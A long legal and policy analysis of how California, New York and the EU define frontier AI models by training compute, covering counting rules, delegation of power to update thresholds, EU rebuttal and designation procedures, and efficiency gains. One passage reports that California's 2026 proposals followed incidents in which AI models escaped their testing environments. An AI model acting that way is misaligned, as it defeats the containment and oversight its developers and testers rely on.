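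The loss is limited for models that outsiders distill, because the original act placed its duties on "large developers", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that distilled a competitor's model for $8 million would have made a frontier model but owed no duties for it. The clause mainly covered the smaller models of companies already subject to the act, as the July version of SB 53 did in a different way.

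New York also dropped the RAISE Act's ban on deploying frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban in October 2025 as a major difference from California's law, but Gluck's comparison of the amended act does not include it. Gluck finds that the New York act, unlike California's, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research. A private university that trained a model above 10^26 operations would therefore be a frontier developer under California's law, and a large one if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million.

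### Reading the California definitions

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights. Company B downloads the model and fine-tunes it for legal work with another 10^24 operations. The statute is unclear on whether B now has a frontier model or is a frontier developer.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the total "shall include computing for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning". If this means every operation that went into the model, whoever performed it, the total for B's model is

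2 × 10^26 + 10^24 = 2.01 × 10^26

and B has a frontier model. But the same sentence goes on to describe the fine-tuning and other changes as those "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". B could argue that the sentence assumes a single developer and adds up that developer's own work. In that case B's total is 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold.

The wording favors the cumulative reading. "The developer" is the subject of the clause about modifications, but nothing in the sentence requires the same developer to have carried out the "original training run." The words "preceding foundation model" also fit a model obtained from someone else. It would also be strange if A's model stopped being a frontier model because another company had trained it slightly more.

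B's model is probably a frontier model, but B is probably not a frontier developer. That term means a person who has trained, or started training, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the technical specification. B has personally used only 10^24 operations, so it could be a frontier developer only if the specification's method of counting also credits B with A's computing. That reading would make the quoted phrase redundant, because if training a frontier model in any amount were enough, the definition could have ended after the words "frontier model". Courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect.

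If so, the law covers the model but not the company selling it. B does not have to publish a transparency report or tell the state about a critical safety incident. A has to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but a version that B has altered from A's published weights and sells under B's own name is arguably no longer A's. SB 1047 would have handled this example better. B's 10^24 operations fell short of the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25, so B's model would have been a derivative, for which A retained some responsibility.

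Lawfare describes the risks of both readings. If the count is cumulative and everyone who fine-tunes a model becomes a frontier developer, a company such as Airbnb, which uses the open-weight Qwen models extensively, might qualify after adapting one for customer service. This assumes that the Qwen model was itself above or close to 10^26. If the count is not cumulative, application companies such as Cursor and Harvey could deploy models at or near the frontier with little oversight. Lawfare suggests a compromise of counting cumulative compute for the model but restricting who counts as a frontier developer. The statute already comes close to this if the extra phrase in the developer definition has the effect suggested above. The compromise spares Airbnb but leaves B's model without a responsible developer.

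The definitions are harder to apply when two companies each do part of the training. If C trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and D trains it further with 5 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes D's model a frontier model on the cumulative reading. But neither company has used 10^26 operations, so there may be no frontier developer. This could happen without any intent to evade the law, since companies ordinarily build on openly released models.

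The definition omits some kinds of computing. A distilled model has its own original training run, and the statute does not add the computing that went into the model it imitates, because distillation creates a new model and doesn't modify a "preceding" one. The text also does not mention abandoned runs or the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. A developer could reasonably leave out a failed run that contributed nothing to the finished model. Whether to count artificial data is less clear, because producing it can take a great deal of computing and may improve the model substantially, but "training run" does not naturally describe it.

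The words "initiated" and "intends" bring a company under the law before it has a finished model. A developer that starts a run planned to reach 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, before any model has passed 10^26. The developer's own budget would normally show what it intends. Its status is less clear if it stops early, for example at 6 × 10^25. The definition probably no longer fits then, because the developer has not used enough computing and no longer intends to.

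SB 53 also defines "deploy", which the Seoul commitments left undefined. It means letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software, unless the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they deploy the model. Google's 22-day delay would have been a violation if the law had applied in March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the compute threshold, and the experimental release had counted as a deployment. Google could have invoked the exception, and a court would then have had to decide whether the release was mainly for gathering feedback.

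### Who may change the number

A president can withdraw an executive order in a day, as happened to Executive Order 14110, but changing a number in a statute takes another statute, unless the original lets someone else change it. In California, a bill needs a majority in both houses and either the governor's signature or a veto override, and an ordinary bill passed in one year takes effect the following January. If the Department of Technology recommends a new figure at the start of 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it take effect immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, which requires two-thirds of each house.

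Legislatures can avoid this delay by delegating to an agency. Under the constitutional nondelegation doctrine, Congress must include an "intelligible principle" in the statute to guide the agency. The Supreme Court applied that lenient test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A federal law requiring the Secretary of Commerce to set a compute threshold that covers models posing serious risks to national security would very likely meet this test.

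State courts apply their own limits on delegating legislative power. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court considered a proposed city ordinance that tied firefighters' pay to what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Opponents argued that the city would be letting outsiders make its decision. The court disagreed, reasoning that a legislative body must settle the fundamental policy itself and provide safeguards against abuse, but can leave the details to a standard that changes over time. The case suggests that a California statute could define a frontier model by comparison with other companies' models, provided that the method of comparison was clear.

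New York's highest court has been stricter in some cases. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down a health council's rules on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The RAISE Act gives New York regulators what Gluck calls direct rulemaking authority, whereas California's law provides for recommendations to the Legislature. New York regulators could plausibly use that authority to explain how a developer should count operations spent on artificial data. But regulators implementing a statute ordinarily cannot replace a number written in it, so the Department of Financial Services would have a weak legal basis for changing 10^26 to 10^25.

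The California Attorney General's lost power to decide by regulation which developers the bill covered would probably have survived a legal challenge. The July text stated the aim of covering well-resourced developers at the frontier, listed five factors to consider, and barred the Attorney General from adding less well-resourced developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, without new legislation. If such developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal. A fair objection was that the Attorney General, the only official who could sue under the bill, would also have decided whom it covered. The Department of Technology has no such conflict, but legislators chose not to give it the power to make regulations.

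A federal agency would have much more freedom to define which models a statute covers if Congress expressly gave it that choice. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judges' deference to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes but left room for Congress to delegate a definition openly. If a statute covered models "trained with more than 10^26 operations", and an agency announced that computing used for artificial data counts as training, a court would decide for itself what "trained" means. It would give the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. If the statute instead covered models above "a level of training compute that the Secretary shall set", and the Secretary chose 10^27, the court would ask whether the Secretary had stayed within the delegated power and given adequate reasons.

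Federal drafters therefore have a strong reason to write the power to update into the text, and to state whether it covers only the number or also the metric. If an agency relied on a vague, general power when replacing a compute test with a capability test, it would also risk a challenge under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance.

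*Loper Bright* does not bind state courts interpreting state law, but California's main precedent, *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), draws a similar distinction. When the Legislature has delegated lawmaking power to an agency, courts ask only whether the agency's regulation is within that power and reasonably necessary. When an agency is merely interpreting a statute, courts use their own judgment and give the agency's view weight according to the circumstances. SB 53 gives the Department of Technology no delegated power over the definitions, so its opinion on whether B is a frontier developer would be advice to the Legislature and, at most, an argument in court. Lawfare's statement that the department "can update this definition" is therefore too strong.

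### California's definitions review

The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027, and another is due every year after that. In each report, the department must say whether the Legislature should change three of the law's definitions, and in what way. Under the statute, the aim is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers with ample resources.

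The department has to take five matters into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards or federal rules.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it.
4. How simple it is to determine who and what is covered.
5. Whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

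The last three criteria favor compute and revenue figures over capability tests, which come later and may give different results depending on who runs them. But the committee's September analysis expressly allows for recommendations based on capabilities or other factors, since more efficient training may reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

A single compute figure also cannot always track both the most advanced models and the most dangerous ones. Suppose the leading developers come to use 5 × 10^27 operations for their best models, while better methods let a small company build a model with a dangerous level of biological skill using 3 × 10^25. The department would need to recommend a figure well above 10^26 to keep "frontier model" at the frontier, but one below 3 × 10^25 to cover the small company's model. The higher figure better fits the statute's stated aims, and the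 Legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may need "additional legislation" in future. Adding a capability test as an alternative, joined by *or*, could cover the dangerous small model while the compute figure rose, but would make the law less predictable.

The department's recommendations must align with any definition adopted in federal law or regulation, so far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. Congress could therefore influence California's wording even with a law that left state rules in force. Proposals such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the draft Great American AI Act would affect the review in this way only if enacted. In November 2026, Newsom was still describing California as filling a vacuum left by the lack of federal AI rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous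 OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The California Department of Technology invited comments, due before June 1, 2026, through an online form with separate entries for the three terms. The form's privacy notice allows the department to publish every response with the submitter's name. The department's entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 7, 2026.

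Before that report was due, the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, published recommendations for much stronger state rules, which could make the definitions more important. The recommendations, published on November 18, 2026, followed a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies", require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the authority to order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors.

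If the proposed standards apply to all AI companies, as worded, some duties would no longer depend on the 10^26 figure. But CalMatters describes one of the recommendations as applying to developers of "large AI systems", which suggests that legislators would still need a size test for at least part of the package. SB 53 requires a company just above the threshold to publish documents and report incidents, and under the proposals the state could also order it to shut down its model. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, less than four weeks before the definitions report is due.

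## The European Union's systemic-risk threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines its most strictly regulated models by comparison with the best ones, as the Seoul commitments did, but uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to settle most cases. Unlike the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, the EU's creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the affected party proves otherwise.

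The relevant part of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which can do a wide range of tasks competently and be built into other companies' products. A model's provider, usually the company that develops it and releases it under its own name, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

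### How the statute classifies a model

Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" in relative terms, as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to such capabilities that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products that rely on the models.

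Under the classification rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The high-impact test alone would be as hard to apply as the Seoul wording, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

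The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. The provider may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate models below the figure as presenting systemic risks, and it can change the figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

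| Model | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, far behind the best models | Presumed to qualify, but the provider can rebut this | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, far behind the best models | Presumed to qualify, but the provider can rebut this | Frontier model, with no rebuttal |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as capable as the best models | Fits the definition without any presumption; the Commission can designate it | Not a frontier model |

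California's rule is simpler, but if it covers a harmless model or misses a dangerous one, the mistake lasts until the legislature amends the statute. The European Commission can correct either mistake for an individual model. Its express power to add models matters because, as Schauer's restaurant example suggests, officials find it easier to make exceptions to a rule than to extend it.

### Rebutting the presumption

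In July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explained how the Commission would handle rebuttals. The provider has the burden of proof and can make either of two arguments.

One argument a provider can make is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises including details such as the architecture and training data. It will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise.

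Suppose the leading developers use 5 × 10^26 FLOP for their best models. A provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and scores far below the leaders has a good case for rebuttal. A provider whose model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has the same low scores has a harder case, because the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. This is odd, because a rebuttal should be able to show that a large training run produced a weak model. The best justification is that providers submit their own benchmark results and have a reason to choose tests on which their models do badly.

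The other argument is that the model presents no systemic risk despite its high-impact capabilities. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. For example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon still counts as a systemic-risk model even if its provider trained it to refuse such requests. Otherwise, providers could avoid having to assess their safeguards by claiming that the safeguards work.

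*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that a model belongs in the category only if it has high-impact capabilities and also exhibits systemic risk as Article 3 defines it. The wording of Article 51 weighs against this reading, because a model "shall be classified" if it meets *any* of the listed conditions, and exhibiting systemic risk is not a separate condition. Article 52 gives the reading some support, because it releases a model that presents no such risk. The disagreement mainly affects the burden of proof. Under the Commission's reading, the provider must prove that the risk is absent, whereas under the stricter reading it would be more natural for the Commission to prove that the risk exists.

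A provider must comply with the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Act has no express procedure for removing a model that was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. Providers present their arguments "with" the notification, and only providers of designated models have a right to request reassessment later. A model can therefore stay in the category after it stops matching the most advanced models, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on comparison with those models.

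### Designating models below the figure

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. *Annex XIII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The annex does not weight the criteria, so a provider cannot calculate in advance whether a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP qualifies.

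The duties apply once the Commission informs a provider of the designation. The provider can request reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. If a provider should have notified the Commission but did not, its duties apply from the moment the model met the condition instead, and the Commission can fine it.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a model that generates proteins. ESM3 took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper says it qualifies on other grounds, such as its specific type of input and output. The AI Act has no separate biology threshold, unlike Biden's executive order, so the Commission would have to decide on ESM3 individually.

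It is harder to say whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and the Commission can designate only those. Its guidelines exclude models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or modeling the weather. Supporters of designation would have to show that designing many kinds of protein counts as a wide range of distinct tasks. If it doesn't, the Commission cannot designate some of the small, specialized models that Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047.

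### What the guidelines count

The statute does not specify how general a general-purpose model must be. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should qualify. The Commission turned this into an indicator, under which a model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. The eight models it used to check the figure had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

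The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission changed its position on several points after a public consultation. The consultation draft had a figure lower than 10^23 FLOP, based partly on models that academic and non-profit groups had trained only for research. The 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models also has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds it but is too narrow to be a general-purpose model.

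For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic (artificial) training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Training a parent model that the developer distills |
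| | Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data |

Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A model that outsiders estimate to be below the European threshold could therefore exceed it.

The rule on discarded data can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Half a trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected from 5 trillion that the developer generated privately with a 400-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the synthetic data took

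2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. If the developer could count only the tokens it kept, the total would be 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. California's statute leaves open whether synthetic data counts at all.

The guidelines are less clear about distillation. They exclude the computation used to train the parent model, so a small model distilled from a very large one could be far below 10^25 FLOP. But they treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model throughout its life, and they cite distillation as a reason for using "model" broadly. The Commission could argue that a provider's own distilled model is part of the original and carries the same duties. The provider's best answer is that a distilled model has its own training run, and that the exclusion would achieve little if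 the parent's status carried over.

The Commission wants providers to estimate their total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* shows that the Act's drafters expected developers to allocate computing resources in advance, which makes such an estimate feasible. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, possibly months before it has a model to test. The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, so a provider that predicts 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could end up with 1.04 × 10^25. The provider must therefore keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the expected total passes the threshold.

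The guidelines also address the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's "experimental" release. Under the guidelines, a provider places a model on the market when it first offers the model in the EU through a chatbot or a programming interface, even for free. Google would therefore have struggled to argue that a model available to all its free users had not yet been released.

### Modifying another company's model

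A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. As an indicator, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is

(3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

A company that uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify this model becomes a provider. The Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities because the original has systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. A company that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP normally does not become a provider.

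The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. Using the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, with D′ as the number of new training tokens, the share is

(6 × N × D′) ÷ (6 × N × D) = D′ ÷ D

The model's size cancels out, so the test is roughly whether the company trained on a third as much data as the original developer did.

If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant fixed threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In the example above, not knowing the figure would lower the limit by two-thirds. A developer that keeps its compute figures secret can therefore create legal duties for companies that build on its models.

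The rule solves one of the problems with California's definitions, under which there might be no frontier developer if two companies each do part of the training. In the earlier example, D's 5 × 10^25 operations are well over a third of C's 6 × 10^25, so D would clearly be a provider in Europe.

However, a similar gap remains for smaller modifications. Suppose training the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold, and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the second company used less than a third of the original's compute. Under the indicator, neither company is the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission could still find that the modification made a significant difference, but it would need evidence beyond the compute figures.

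The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test. A company can change a model's behavior substantially with much less training, for example by teaching it to answer requests it used to refuse. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging modifications by changes in behavior instead of compute. That would fit the stated purpose better, but the company would have to test both versions, while the compute rule requires only a calculation.

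### The legal force of the guidelines

The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, but the 10^23 indicator and the one-third rule come from the Commission's guidelines on how to interpret it. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter a good deal in practice because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission can also amend or withdraw them without a vote in Parliament.

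The AI Act and the European Commission's guidelines could conflict over a model that matches the most capable models but was trained with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Article 52 requires notification when a model "meets the condition" of having high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But in its guidelines, the Commission considers that, until it adopts further criteria, only meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or making a sufficiently large modification to a model with high-impact capabilities triggers notification. A provider following the guidelines would therefore not notify the Commission, even though its model meets the statutory definition.

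The statute's wording favors a broader duty to notify, but the Commission's reading is easier to apply because a provider may not know whether its model matches competitors' best work. The Commission would have difficulty fining a company for relying on its published guidelines, but the Court would not have to adopt the Commission's reading. The model's classification is separate from the duty to notify. Under the same guidelines, the duties to assess and reduce risks begin as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, so a provider could have those duties without having to notify the Commission.

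### Proposals for a different test

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, coordinated a pool of experts to study how to classify models. The European Commission (2025) published six of the resulting studies in October 2025. The studies informed the guidelines, but they are external and don't bind the Commission.

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose keeping a compute threshold but reviewing and adjusting it regularly. They also propose that developers give notification when they commit resources to pre-training, much as the guidelines now require. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. That would match the number in California and New York, but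 the European count would still include more kinds of computation. Models between the current threshold and 10^26 would lose the presumption, though the Commission could designate any that remained dangerous.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond compute to address whether a model is general-purpose. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* presents a version of the framework that tests four areas of ability and combines the results into a single measure of generality. The areas are attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualization, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. This approach is closer to the statutory definition than the 10^23 FLOP criterion, under which a speech transcription model can wrongly appear to be general-purpose.

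CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that another study proposes reach, the number of people using a model, as an indicator of systemic risk. Reach already appears in Annex XIII and in the definition of systemic risk, so the Commission could use it in designation decisions without changing the law. But the Commission would still need a compute figure for notification before training.

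### Changes through 2026

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. This duty is stronger than the advisory role of California's Department of Technology, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the Act sets no formula or deadline for making one.

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP has grown quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* identified only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, with officially reported training compute above the threshold, and a few others that outsiders estimated to be above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that he expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months. He reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed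 to one.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. If the Commission raises the threshold before clarifying those criteria, it will rely more on designating individual models while providers still have little idea how it will use that power.

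In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, but did not change the 10^25 presumption, the rebuttal procedure or the designation power. The European Commission marks the passages that the Omnibus changed in its consolidated text of July 27, 2026, and none are in Articles 51 or 52. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the postponements in the Omnibus apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, while the rules for general-purpose models continued on schedule. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models, with powers to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties.

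A week later, on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, whose duties had applied since August 2, 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the start date for fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

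## Whether training compute still identifies the right models

The American and European thresholds are both based on the premise that the models with the largest training runs most need supervision. This was close to true in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models, so training compute is now a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

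### The argument for counting compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds largely on three premises. First, compute correlates with capability. Researchers have repeatedly found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and models with smaller errors usually do better at useful tasks. Second, developers can estimate compute before training, because large runs cost millions of dollars and need careful planning. A law can therefore require precautions during the run, such as protection against theft. Third, outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

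Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues make much the same case in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Both papers add that training compute rises with cost, so a threshold exempts universities and small companies.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge a weakness in the first premise. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They rate compute's correlation with risk as medium and that of capability tests as medium to high, but they rate compute higher for ease of measurement, resistance to manipulation and outside verification. They argue for compute as a cruder measure that is cheap and available early. That argument gets weaker if compute becomes less correlated with risk or harder to count.

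### More capability from less compute

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then refine it in post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then learned to use post-training to make models reason through problems at length, which produced large gains with little compute.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, examined the effect in an article with policy writers from Google DeepMind. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. The reasoning training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The comparison is only suggestive, because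 it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and because o1 also used more compute to answer each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides firmer evidence, since DeepSeek tested it at different points in its reasoning training. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, and the training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

GPT-5 is a more awkward case for compute thresholds. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, including programming. Epoch AI's explanation is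 that new methods let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, and that competition left OpenAI no time to apply them to a larger model.

A tenfold reduction in pre-training compute can move a model out of California's definition. Suppose a developer would once have used 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 10^24 for post-training, or 1.01 × 10^26 in total. If reasoning training of 10^24 FLOP lets it use only 10^25 for pre-training, the total falls to 1.1 × 10^25. The model performs equally well, but its total compute is far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

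The record up to late 2025 suggests that the American threshold was too high to identify the best models. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. It estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so those models used less than 6.3 × 10^25. California's law would probably have missed most state-of-the-art models if it had applied throughout that period, whereas the European threshold would have covered any that used at least half as much compute as GPT-4.

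Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that this effect was temporary. Expanding post-training took little extra compute only because it started so small. Once it takes up a large part of the compute budget, tripling it nearly triples the total. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted that training compute would return to its earlier growth, and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. If so, the largest runs should again produce most of the best models. Thresholds chosen before the change would still be off by about a factor of ten, and regulators would need to adjust them.

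### What three years of better methods do to a fixed number

Pre-training has also become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, the requirement after t years is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table applies three values in this range to an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023.

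| Yearly improvement | Compute needed in October 2026 | When the requirement fell below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Late 2025 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Early 2025 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | Spring 2024 |

The last row is hard to believe as a three-year average for general ability. A single Nvidia A100 chip could perform that many operations in about two and a half weeks, by Heim and Koessler's figures. But even the lowest estimate puts the ability below both legal thresholds. A developer could now reproduce what Biden's order was meant to cover and have no duties under California's frontier definitions. The European presumption would not apply either, though the Commission could still designate the model.

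Openly released models from 2025 were already in this range. A contributor to the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives the figures for two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and they use about 30 billion and 37 billion parameters at a time. The standard approximation gives

Kimi K2: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

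DeepSeek-R1-0528: 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The DeepSeek model's pre-training compute is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The European count would also include the compute used for reasoning training and for generating any private synthetic data, but these would have to total twice the pre-training compute for the model to reach 10^25 FLOP. Such models usually trail the leaders, though not for long. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

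Legislators do not necessarily need to cut the thresholds threefold every year to match efficiency gains. Heim and Koessler regard that pace as the fastest that a threshold might need to fall. Danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. A model's ability to find software flaws is less alarming once defenders have used it for a year to fix their own systems. This argument works better for hacking than for biological weapons, where defenses such as vaccines take longer to put in place.

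### Whether anyone can estimate and check the figure

The second premise, that developers know their compute in advance, still holds for pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. That advice is now outdated. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in six to ten months if pre-training stayed the same size.

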